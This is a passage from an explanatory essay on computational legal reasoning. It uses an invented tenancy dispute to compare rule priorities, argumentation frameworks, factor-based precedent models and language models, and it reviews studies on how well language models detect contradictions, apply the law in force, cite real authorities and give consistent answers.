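P1   X is later than Y            =>  X > Y      gives R3 > R4
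P2   X is more specific than Y    =>  X > Y      gives R4 > R3
```

The conflict is now between the priority rules P1 and P2, so the program needs a priority between them. Many legal systems follow the old maxim that a later general law does not displace an earlier special law, which gives much the same result as Linna and Linna's view that the later law prevails only over laws of identical scope. Encoding the maxim as P2 > P1 makes R4 beat R3, and the landlord wins. But this maxim has exceptions too. If parliament discussed public housing in the debate on the winter ban and still wrote "no landlord", a court might well decide that parliament meant the newer Act to override the older one. The program cannot settle what parliament meant, so it should prompt the judge for an answer.

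Some conflicting rules have no accepted order of priority. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a logic program for Italian criminal law whose developers met this problem when encoding court rulings. In 2022 a court in Bari held that neck pain was only pain, not a medical condition, although a higher court had earlier ruled otherwise. The answer depends on whether the later ruling or the higher court's ruling takes priority. The program labels such a case a contradiction and does not choose between the rulings.

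Recording priorities for a whole legal system would be a huge job. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls defining all the rules and their relations "a monumental undertaking". The number of possible pairs explains why. One collection that Sami and colleagues studied has only 1,755 clauses, but these form about 1.5 million pairs. Few of those pairs conflict, and it is difficult to know which ones do.

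### Arguments and attacks

A list of priorities gives a result without showing the debate behind it. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to represent that debate. A Dung framework contains only arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. *Solving Advanced Argumentation Problems with Answer Set Programming* (Brewka, Diller and colleagues, 2019) describes the arguments as abstract items without logical structure. The framework determines which arguments can be accepted together.

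Five arguments cover the January dispute:

- A: The landlord may end the lease, because of R4.
- B: The landlord may not end the lease, because of R3.
- C: R3 prevails, because it is the later law. (C attacks A.)
- D: R4 prevails, because it is the more specific law. (D attacks B.)
- E: A later general law does not displace an earlier special one. (E attacks C.)

A and B also attack each other, as do C and D.

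The grounded solution is the cautious one. It starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks and rejecting every argument those attack. This may leave other arguments with no remaining attackers, so it accepts those too and repeats the process until nothing changes. Any argument neither accepted nor rejected is undecided.

A preferred solution is more permissive. It is a set of arguments, as large as possible, that do not attack each other and that together counterattack every attacker. There can be several such sets, and each is a coherent, defensible position.

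| Arguments in play | Grounded solution | Preferred solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Nothing accepted | {A} or {B} |
| A, B, C, D | Nothing accepted | {A, D} or {B, C} |
| A, B, C, D, E | {A, D, E} | {A, D, E} |

In the second row every argument has an attacker, so the grounded solution is empty. The preferred solutions are in effect the two parties' cases. The landlord relies on R4 and specificity, and the tenant relies on R3 and the later date. When E is added, nothing attacks it, so the grounded solution accepts E and rejects C. This leaves D without an attacker, so D defeats B and the grounded solution also accepts A. If the tenant replies that parliament meant "no landlord" to include public landlords, and this reply and E attack each other, the grounded solution is empty again. A lawyer can then see that the case depends on what parliament intended.

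Somebody had to write those arguments and attacks by hand, and might have left some out. ASPIC+, a framework developed by Henry Prakken, Sanjay Modgil and others, builds them from the rules. It chains facts with strict and defeasible rules to form arguments, then identifies three kinds of attack. An opponent can dispute a premise, for example by showing that the arrears are five months, not seven. An opponent can argue for the opposite conclusion, as R3 does against R4. Or an opponent can accept the facts and the rule but deny that the rule applies in this situation. Priorities determine whether attacks of the first two kinds succeed, and Dung's method then computes the solutions. Modgil and Prakken proved that, under certain conditions on the rules and priorities, the conclusions ASPIC+ accepts together never contradict each other.

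In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue that argumentation is the best basis for explaining legal AI because it preserves the contestable character of law. They list testing in actual courts as future work. The example gives their view some support, since the table shows a judge what each side needs to establish. It also shows a limit of the framework, which treats E as decisive only because nobody entered a reply to it.

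### Whether "undecided" helps a judge

A judge has to decide, so a program that returns "undecided" may seem to have failed. When a fact is unproven, the burden of proof determines which party loses. No comparable rule settles an open question of law, so the court has to choose an answer and justify it.

To help with that, the program has to report both that the result is undecided and what it depends on, as with the gap about R2. Here it depends on whether R3 or R4 prevails. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), a design for Indian courts, takes roughly this approach when the precedents it would cite conflict. It specifies that the system should report the type of conflict, mark its confidence as low and suggest looking for a ruling by a larger bench. The stated reason is that someone without a lawyer is better served by honest uncertainty than by a confident answer based on one side of the dispute.

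Reporting these conflicts as undecided creates two problems. First, a program with too few priorities will report settled questions as undecided. If the encoder had forgotten R3 > R1, every ordinary winter eviction would come out as undecided, and judges would soon learn to ignore the warning. Second, an agency processing thousands of files cannot leave them undecided, so somebody will set a default such as "if undecided, allow the eviction". That default ranks R4 above R3, as a written priority would, but without giving reasons.

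So "undecided" is a good output for a judge if the encoding already contains the priorities that lawyers agree on. It also reflects only the sources in the program, and there may be a transitional provision or an appeal judgment about R3 and R4 that nobody encoded.

### Whether language models find contradictions

A language model does not need a list of priorities. It can process the text of both Acts and may have learned all three principles, but it may not detect the conflict between R3 and R4 or report it to the user.

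Models find many conflicts when researchers ask about them directly and first narrow down the pairs to check. Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in a local government's human-resources policies. They narrowed the 1.5 million pairs of clauses to 490 candidates, then asked a model to check each one. When GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 of the planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it also saw the five clauses before and after each, it confirmed 76 and raised 5 false alarms. The most common false alarms involved a general rule and its exception. Policies often state the exception in the next clause, so the added context helped the models recognise these pairs. The models tested found 82–94% of the contradictions within one policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies. R3 and R4 are also in separate documents, because they belong to different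 Acts.

Giving a language model a whole document and asking it for contradictions worked badly. Mistral Large 3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick found more than 90% of the planted conflicts within documents, but fewer than 14% of the conflicts they reported were among those planted. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem with real privacy policies. Only 18 of 120 contradictions reported by language models were real, and none of the 18 was found by every model with every prompt. The older specialised tools it tested found no contradictions.

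Planted contradictions may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies in which 87% of the conflicts were artificial. They therefore also looked for conflicts that nobody had planted and confirmed five, three in a university's regulations and two in an American federal personnel manual. In one of the five, two policies required different forms for the same discrimination report. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek lawmaking, predicts that models will mistake provisions that delay a law's start date for contradictions, though experts have not yet checked its results.

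### Whether they settle conflicts silently

A judge is more likely to ask who wins than to ask for a list of contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) measured how much this matters in *Solving versus Verifying*, using contradictory facts rather than contradictory rules. They added a conflicting sentence to American tax cases, such as "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" where the couple file separately. The models could return an amount of tax or decline to answer.

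The four models that did best on the original cases (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory ones. In 63–76% of cases they returned the same amount as before the contradictory sentence was added. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models to check the facts for consistency, they flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini computed $6,621 for Alice with and without the conflict, but named the conflict correctly when asked to look for one. The answer format left no room for comments, so the results may understate how often the models would report a conflict. Adding a separate consistency check, and withholding the answer when it found a contradiction, raised the share of contradictory cases declined to 70–83% across all six tested models. It lowered accuracy on consistent cases by at most about five percentage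 points.

The check was weakest where the conflict depended on law. The models caught 95–97% of the contradictions between joint and separate filing, but only 30–59% of those between "has a child" and "no dependents". A child must meet further legal tests to count as a dependent, so some of these pairs may not be contradictions. R3 and R4 are closer to this second type because whether they conflict depends on a legal argument about scope.

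Research on outdated law suggests that a model that settles a conflict between rules silently may favour the newer rule. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases from around 2021, when a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases that the older statutes still governed. Applying the new Code to an old-law case accounted for 69–94% of each model's errors. The models were 88–100% accurate at telling which law a provision came from, so they did not lack the knowledge. A hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 15%.

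German results are less clear. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) also found that models often apply the wrong version of a statute and rarely express doubt. But the models did significantly better on recent periods than on older ones only when they searched the web. Giving them statutes already filtered by date helped far more. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of single-provision questions from memory and in 81% with the filtered texts.

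Choosing the version of a law that is in force is a different task from choosing between two Acts that are both in force. A model that tends to select newer law might well apply R3 and decide for the tenant without mentioning R4, but neither experiment tested this.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the later-law principle. Some of its 1,127 multiple-choice questions concern implicit repeal, where a later EU act displaces an earlier one without saying so. Given both texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8% of these correctly. Subtle alterations to the texts, such as changes to dates or to the relation between provisions, reduced its accuracy to 4.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but that is a lot to ask, since a lawyer given a doctored statute might also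 go wrong. The result is mainly a reason for courts to control which texts the model receives.

Models can misapply the priorities between rules even when those priorities are spelled out. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with invented words, so that the models could not rely on memory. The puzzles contain general rules, exceptions and sources of different rank, and new information arrives one piece at a time. GPT-5.1, which was not the best of the nine models, gave the right answer 64% of the time on easy chains of default rules and 55% on hard ones. Several models correctly stated that a new fact weakened a conclusion but still kept the conclusion, a mistake that a solver for defeasible logic would not make.

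### A real conflict in the American tax code

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) compares a language model and a rule-based program on a conflict in section 121 of the US tax code. The section lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from tax, or $500,000 for a couple. People who have to move early for work get a reduced limit. The reduction applies to the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but the section does not specify which applies when only one spouse has lived in the house long enough. In the test case, adding the spouses' separate limits gives $375,000, while starting from the joint limit gives a different figure.

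GPT-4o found the conflict with one of three prompts, and that prompt quoted the ambiguous phrase. Adding a Prolog version of the section to the prompt did not help. The researchers ran each prompt once, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

The Prolog program flagged the conflict every time, but only after the researchers, with help from GPT-5 and earlier work by Sarah Lawsky, encoded both readings of the section and had the program compare the results. Its first version contained only one reading and could not have found the conflict. With both readings encoded, the program could also search for families whose tax depends on the reading, which is useful to a legislator. The program did not discover the two readings itself; Lawsky had already identified them. Tax officials had settled the question in practice with a regulation that adds up the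 separate limits, so a program containing only the statute would still report it as open.

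## Reasoning from precedents with factors

R2 protects tenants who "could not reasonably have avoided" their hardship, but a list of priorities does not help a program apply those words to a particular tenant. A judge would look at how earlier courts decided similar cases. Some symbolic systems do this by comparing factors, which are recurring patterns of facts that favour one side in a type of dispute. Under R2, "the tenant had a long warning" favours the landlord and "there was little other work nearby" favours the tenant.

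The method comes from two systems for American trade secrets law. HYPO described cases by dimensions, which could vary in degree. CATO, a program for teaching students to argue from cases, replaced the dimensions with factors that are either present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26 factors, thirteen for each side. For example, one factor favors the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and another favors the defendant if the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum. The absence of a factor normally favors neither side. Security measures are the exception, with one factor for having taken them and another for having taken none, though a company with weak measures may have neither factor.

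*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on this kind of reasoning, defines a case as the set of factors present and the party that won, and omits the rest of the judgment.

### Citing, distinguishing and countering

Suppose two courts have already ruled on R2. Both precedents are invented. The last row assumes the January tenant has proven that the factory was the only large employer in town.

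| Case | Factors for the tenant | Factors for the landlord | Was the hardship avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry | Not to blame for the job loss; little other work nearby | Long warning | No |
| Cannery | Not to blame for the job loss | Long warning; turned down a job | Yes |
| January case | Not to blame for the job loss; little other work nearby | Long warning | ? |

Now suppose the landlord also proves that the January tenant turned down a job in the next town. CATO would build an argument in three steps:

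1. The tenant cites the favourable precedent that shares the most factors with the new case. This is Quarry, which shares three.
2. The landlord can distinguish Quarry by pointing out that nobody turned down a job there. The landlord can also cite a counterexample, meaning a precedent for the other side that shares at least as many factors. Cannery qualifies because it also shares three.
3. The tenant distinguishes Cannery, where the court did not find that work was scarce, and tries to downplay the job offer.

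CATO allows a party to downplay a difference only with a related factor. In a trade secrets case, for example, a party can downplay the fact that the defendant did not deceive anyone by pointing out that the defendant bribed an employee, because deception and bribery are both improper ways to get information. The program gives a judge the best arguments on each side, but it does not decide between them.

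### When a precedent binds

Without the job offer, the landlord has no way to distinguish Quarry. Everything that helped the tenant there is present again, and nothing new helps the landlord. John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon set out a formal account of when a precedent binds in 2012. Let W be the winning side's factors in the precedent and L the losing side's, and let W′ and L′ be the same two sides' factors in the new case. In its simplest form, the rule is:

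```
If  W ⊆ W′  and  L′ ⊆ L,  the same side must win.
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have all the factors that favoured the earlier winner, and any factor it has that favours the earlier loser must also have been present in the precedent. The new case is then at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was.

The January case meets both conditions for Quarry, so the court must find the hardship unavoidable. If the tenant had also spent the year looking for work, the tenant's case would be stronger and the result the same. With the rejected job offer added, the landlord has a factor absent from Quarry and the tenant has one absent from Cannery, so neither precedent binds and the court can decide either way.

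Bench-Capon explains the rule in terms of preferences. The decision in Quarry shows that the court ranked the tenant's two factors together above a long warning. A later court is bound if deciding the other way would make the set of preferences inconsistent.

This version, the result model, uses all of the winner's factors, while the reason model uses only those the court needed to justify its decision. Bench-Capon illustrates the difference with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute about the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff had kept the recipe secure and was the only maker of the drink, but others could easily have copied it. On the result model, the case helps only later plaintiffs who have both advantages. The court did not mention uniqueness when it rejected the copying argument, so Bench-Capon concludes that security measures alone were enough.

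The reason model makes more precedents usable, but someone has to work out what the earlier court relied on. Linna and Linna noted that courts do not label this, and Bench-Capon infers it partly from what the court left out. Another lawyer might draw a different conclusion from the same omissions.

The rule also takes no account of a precedent's age or which court decided it. Bench-Capon concedes that actual courts might not follow the rule. It fits common-law countries best because continental European lawyers, as Santosh and colleagues explain, mostly condense important decisions into general rules of interpretation instead of comparing facts.

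### When precedents conflict

Suppose a third court decides a case called Depot, which has exactly the same factors as Quarry, and finds the hardship avoidable. For the January case, Quarry now requires a decision for the tenant and Depot requires one for the landlord. In classical logic this contradiction would make every conclusion worthless, but here the damage is limited:

| New case | Quarry | Depot | Result |
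|---|---|---|---|
| Same factors as both | Binds for the tenant | Binds for the landlord | Court may decide either way |
| The tenant also looked for work | Binds for the tenant | Does not bind | Tenant wins the point |
| The tenant also turned down a job | Does not bind | Binds for the landlord | Landlord wins the point |

The precedents require contradictory decisions only in cases with exactly this combination of factors. A court may decide such a case for either side, because neither decision adds a new inconsistency. The precedents still constrain courts in all other cases. Depot even settles the case with the rejected job offer, which could previously have been decided for either side.

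Another approach turns each precedent into an argument in a Dung framework. It starts from a default outcome, such as innocence. A more detailed precedent attacks a less detailed one that had the opposite outcome, and the new case attacks every precedent containing a factor that the new case lacks. If the default is in the grounded extension, the new case receives the default outcome.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, show how conflicting precedents can distort this method's results. If two homicide cases have identical factors but one ended in conviction and the other in acquittal, they attack each other, so the grounded solution accepts neither. The conviction also attacks the default of innocence, so the solution does not accept that either. The program therefore returns "guilty" even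 though it has accepted no precedent for guilt. Paulino-Passos and Toni propose a variant that avoids this by keeping only "surprising" and "sufficient" cases, roughly those that change what the other cases would lead one to expect.

In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023), the same researchers compared three ways of handling conflicting cases. In one dataset, the task was to predict which of 6,172 American defendants would reoffend. The original method averaged 49% accuracy when the researchers kept the conflicting cases, 57% when they deleted them, and 64% when they gave each group of identical cases its majority outcome. With the conflicting cases kept, their variant did little better than the original, at 52%.

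A majority vote is a reasonable way to predict behaviour but a poor way to settle the law, since one supreme court judgment can outweigh twenty from lower courts. The conflict may also arise because the case descriptions omit a relevant fact. Paulino-Passos and Toni give the example of a defendant who was a minor in a system that has no factor for age. Similarly, if the tenant in Depot had large savings that nobody recorded, Quarry and Depot may not conflict.

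### Trees of issues and factors

Comparing plain sets of factors can produce arguments that no lawyer would make. In an example that Bench-Capon discusses, a plaintiff relies on a precedent in which the defendant used deception, whereas the new defendant bribed an employee. The plaintiff can sensibly reply that bribery is just as improper. The program also generates the reply that the information in the precedent was available elsewhere, a weakness that the new plaintiff's case lacks, but this has nothing to do with how the defendant obtained the information. Bench-Capon's remedy is to group factors under the issues they bear on, so that a party can answer a point only with something relevant to it.

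An abstract dialectical framework provides this structure. In Dung's frameworks, one condition applies to every argument: a program accepts it only if all its attackers are defeated. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks for Legal Reasoning*, explain that the newer frameworks give each node its own acceptance condition. The ANGELIC method uses them to build a tree that runs from the outcome through the issues down to the factors. For R1 and R2 it might look like this:

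```
OUTCOME   the landlord may end the lease under R1
            accept if  arrears are at least 2 months
                  and  not [hardship exception]

ISSUE     hardship exception
            accept if  the arrears arose from hardship
                  and  the hardship was unavoidable

ISSUE     the hardship was unavoidable
            accept if  not to blame  and  little other work
                  and  not [turned down a job]              Quarry
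            reject if  long warning  and  turned down a job
                  and  not [little other work]              Cannery
            otherwise  ask the judge
```

The upper conditions are ordinary logic taken from the statute, and the last one comes from the precedents. Each condition refers only to the nodes directly beneath it, so if a higher court overruled Quarry, the encoder would edit one node. The last line is a design choice, and an encoder who wrote "otherwise reject" instead would make the landlord win every case without a binding precedent.

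In *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2015) rebuilt CATO in this form. They later worked with a law firm to apply ANGELIC to claims for hearing loss caused by noise. In these systems, a person usually decides which of the lowest-level factors are present.

### A hybrid for the right to a fair trial

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon want learned classifiers to take over that step. In their design, set out in *Reasoning with Legal Cases* (2022), classifiers ascribe factors to a case, meaning that they identify from the facts which factors it contains. The tree then derives the outcome. The researchers chose Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, which others had often used for predicting outcomes directly from text.

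Their tree has five issues, 18 intermediate factors and 34 basic ones. A trial complies with Article 6 only if it satisfies all five issues: general fairness, a public hearing, a reasonable time, the presumption of innocence and the minimum rights of the defence. Lower in the tree, some conditions need only one of several factors. For example, a delay was not unreasonable if the applicant caused it or if it was justified.

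*Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (2023) then reported the experiment. Twenty-seven final-year law students labelled judgments by reading the court's legal reasoning section. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a separate Hierarchical BERT classifier for each of the 57 nodes, using 673 cases, 487 of them violations. The classifiers' only input was the court's statement of the facts. Each ran 20 times, with a fifth of the cases held back for testing.

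| Level of the tree | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label | F1 for finding nodes that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 81% | 79% | 0.55 |
| Intermediate factors | 88% | 89% | 0.37 |
| Basic factors | 88% | 90% | 0.38 |

The accuracy figures look good only because most nodes are irrelevant to most cases. At the two lower levels, a program that always gave the more common answer would have been slightly more accurate. The F1 scores are more informative, ranging from 0 to about 0.75 for individual basic factors. The classifiers did worst on factors that few cases contain. The labels for basic factors were also less reliable, because labelling 34 of them had proved too demanding in a pilot. The researchers instead calculated those labels from the students' answers one level up, using a formula that they admit is not guaranteed to be right.

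Mumford and colleagues call the results very encouraging, but the classifiers predicted only whether a node was relevant to a case, not whether the trial had satisfied it. A classifier could correctly label a case as being about delay without predicting whether the delay was justified, which must be known to derive a verdict from the tree. The researchers report no accuracy for verdicts in this experiment.

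The texts may be part of the difficulty. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, the same group found that people could not classify verdicts accurately from the facts alone, whatever their legal background. Current language models would probably find relevant factors better than these 2023 classifiers, but they cannot recover information that the statement of facts leaves out.

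### Learning the rules from decided cases

Experts wrote the Article 6 tree by hand. Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (2025), had a program learn the rules too. A classifier first turns each case description into yes-or-no facts. A second program, ABALearn, then searches for rules that reproduce the known outcomes. ABALearn generalises from individual cases and adds an exception when a general rule gets a case wrong. In a small example, it learns that a person is guilty if a witness testifies against them, then adds an exception for witnesses who are liars.

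The researchers tested the system on two existing datasets, one on liability for damage and one on a welfare benefit. A language model had written a story for each case. They trained the classifier on 3,000 cases and learned the rules from another 1,000. On the liability cases, the simplest classifier had an F1 of 0.66 for the facts, and the resulting verdicts scored 0.59. Better classifiers raised both to roughly 0.8. The learned rules scored considerably higher when given the correct facts, so most of the loss came from errors in identifying the facts. On both datasets, the complete system beat simple text classifiers, but it did not beat classifiers whose language encoder the researchers had also trained on the cases.

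A rule that a program has learned can be inspected, but it may not make legal sense. Under one example rule, a person who breaches a statutory duty must pay for damage unless the act caused the damage. The rule fits the two sample cases but gets the law of liability backwards. Vasileiadis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rules are long and hard to follow, even when the facts are clean. A judge could still spot the mistake about causation, which would be harder with a classifier that returned only a verdict.

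### Who decides that a factor is present

In the January case, Quarry binds the court if there was "little other work nearby"; otherwise, neither Quarry nor Cannery does. This factor is more specific than the vague phrase in R2, but it is still vague, because the rule of constraint does not define how few jobs count as little or how far away a job can be and still count as nearby.

*Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson) observes that researchers have studied how to weigh factors much more than how to establish them. *Explaining Factor Ascription* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) argues that an explanation of a decision must therefore also cover why a factor was held to be present. The precedents raise the same problem, because somebody had to read Quarry and list its factors. Bench-Capon warns that his own analysis of real trade secrets cases "should not be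 relied on in a court of law".

Language models can now do much of this reading. Gray, Savelka and colleagues used them to propose the list of factors for an area of law from raw court opinions. Extraction works well when the judgment states the answer. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a language model extracted custody outcomes from appeal judgments with F1 scores of about 0.90 to 0.95, close to those of human annotators. But judgments state who received custody, while a finding such as "little other work nearby" requires more interpretation.

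*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) tested factor extraction as part of a complete system. A language model checked whether each precedent was relevant to the new case and listed its factors, and an argumentation program then computed the outcome. The cases were invented credit card applications with ten possible factors. Even for relevant precedents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite extracted the factors correctly only about 80% of the time.

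The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the final outcome. Each cell has two figures because the researchers ran the test twice, first with rejection as the default and then with approval.

| Factors in the new case | Language model plus argumentation program | Better of two single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 24% / 46% | 64% / 60% |
| 8 of 10 | 74% / 66% | 52% / 62% |
| 10 of 10 | 98% / 96% | 28% / 80% |

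Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. But part of the improvement can be explained by the models' tendency to call irrelevant precedents relevant. When a new case has six factors, only about 6% of precedents are relevant. When it has all ten, every precedent is relevant, so the models can't make this mistake. "Correct" here means the answer the argumentation method gives with perfect factors, not the answer a court would give. Both models are old, and newer ones may extract factors more reliably.

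The most recent paper, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, October 2026), examines the internal activity of three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Zhang and Ashley gave the models short passages that each illustrated a CATO factor, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. For all 26 factors, the classifiers ranked passages with the factor above passages without it almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance.

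A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result may reflect vocabulary more than legal understanding. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same internal signal was the best single indicator of two separate CATO factors, "the product could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it". Zhang and Ashley suggest checking whether such overlaps explain errors in a model's answers, but they did not test this.

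Both experiments filtered out doubtful examples before testing. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if other language models confirmed its factor, and 217 of 220 labels then passed a human check. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues kept a story only if a model could recover exactly the factors used to write it. The filters make the labels reliable, but they remove the kind of text a court has to deal with, such as conflicting evidence about whether a town had enough other jobs.

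## How statistical models and language models reach a legal answer

Programs that build arguments from factors need a person or a model to read the case first and list the factors. Statistical models can skip that step and produce an answer directly from the text of the case.

### Outcome classifiers

The best-known early attempt is *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). Aletras and colleagues used 584 judgments on torture, fair trials and private life, half of which had found a violation. Their program counted words and short phrases in parts of each judgment, such as the facts, and learned a weight for each word or phrase. It then predicted the outcome of a new case by adding up the weights of those it found. It was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

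Medvedeva and McBride's objection to taking facts from finished judgments applies here. A judge who has decided that the factory worker could not have avoided the hardship will probably mention that the factory was the only large employer in town. A judge who decided the other way might leave that out and begin with the year's warning. A classifier that gives weight to "only large employer" then does well on finished judgments, because the phrase partly reflects the decision. Aletras and colleagues knew they were using judgments as a stand-in for the parties' submissions, which they could not get.

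### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. What the model learned about law in training is spread over billions of numbers, so a lawyer cannot look up R2 inside it and correct it.

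A language model starts from a prompt. A short system prompt usually sets the role, for example that of an appeal judge, and the user's prompt adds the facts, the parties' arguments and the legal sources. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal. The trial judgments averaged about 229,000 tokens and the model's limit was 128,000, so they had it summarise the long documents first, at the risk of losing important details.

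Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often in text the user doesn't see. This helps because each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. If a model writes its verdict first, the explanation that follows cannot affect that verdict. Even when the steps come first, they may not be what produced the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, its probability is:

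```
p(token) = exp(z / T) / [sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens]
```

Suppose a model has written "The hardship was" and only two continuations are likely. The figures are invented.

| Temperature | "unavoidable" | "avoidable" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 21% |
| 0 (always take the likeliest) | 100% | 0% |

At the usual default temperature of 1.0, four in ten tenants would lose this point through random sampling. Lowering the temperature makes the answer more repeatable but does not change the underlying probabilities the model computes.

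### Retrieval

A model can also work from documents that a search program finds and adds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) built several versions of RAG for cases on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. They used the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law on that article as the source.

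The simplest version cuts the guide into blocks of three paragraphs. Another model turns each block into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program ranks the blocks by how close their embeddings are to that of the case description, and ranks them again by shared keywords. It combines the two rankings with a formula:

```
score(block) = 1 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 1 / (60 + rank by keywords)
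```

A block ranked fourth by both meaning and keywords scores 0.0313, slightly higher than the 0.0307 for a block ranked first by meaning and tenth by keywords. Another model then re-sorts the 30 highest-scoring blocks, and up to 20 of them go into the prompt.

Similarity only roughly indicates legal relevance. If a search on the January case returned the Tenancy Act but missed the Public Housing Act, the model could write a fluent answer without R4. Another version by Engel and colleagues therefore stores the guide as a network. It starts with the Court's four stages of analysis (whether Article 11 applies, whether the state interfered, whether the interference was justified, and what follows) and links each to its legal tests, questions and precedents. A model picks three to seven starting points from a fixed list of 22, so it cannot make up a legal test at this stage. The program then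 follows the links from those points.

The most elaborate version combines both kinds of search. GPT-5 first lists the questions the case raises, then attaches passages and precedents to them, then marks the questions likely to be decisive. The model under test receives this outline and decides the case.

### Invented authorities

In its basic form, a language model does not check what it writes against law reports. Citations follow a strict pattern of names, court, year and page, so a model that has processed huge numbers of them can complete the pattern whether or not the case exists. If a user asks for a precedent on R2, the reply may cite a real judgment or a nonexistent one with plausible names and a plausible date.

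In early tests, Dahl and colleagues (2024), whose results Posner and Saran cite, found that language models gave false information in 58% to 88% of their answers to legal queries. Retrieval reduced these errors, but less than vendors had suggested. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in 2024 and found that the tools still gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time.

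*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports the newest result, which is much better. GPT-5 wrote 200 short opinions in a choice-of-law case, and the researchers found no invented material or logical errors. But the prompt contained the full text of every authority that either side cited, whereas the 2024 tests required models to find authorities themselves, so comparing the two sets of figures does not give a clean measure of progress. Courts are receiving more and more filings with fabricated citations, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

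Engel and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness. Without retrieval, the models could state general principles of human-rights law, but they scored very low on their use of specific precedents. Those scores rose sharply when a search program supplied the passages.

### Different answers to the same question

Because a language model chooses its words partly by random draw, it can decide for the tenant on one run and the landlord on the next. Answers often still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which should remove the randomness. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) described legal disputes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 and asked which side should win. According to Posner and Saran, some models gave inconsistent answers to identical questions in up to 50% of queries, even at temperature zero. One cause is rounding. Servers process many requests together, which can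 slightly change the results of the model's arithmetic. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

Newer models can be far more consistent. GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions of the choice-of-law case 25 times at temperature 1.0, and the outcome never changed within a version. Rewording the system prompt to say that the case was part of an experiment made no difference. Gemini 3 Pro was just as consistent. But this is only one dispute, and its materials point fairly clearly to an answer. Outcomes are more likely to vary when two answers are nearly tied, which is also when a judge would most want help.

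A court could also fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws. Every run would then normally give the same answer, but another seed might have given the opposite one, and the parties wouldn't know.

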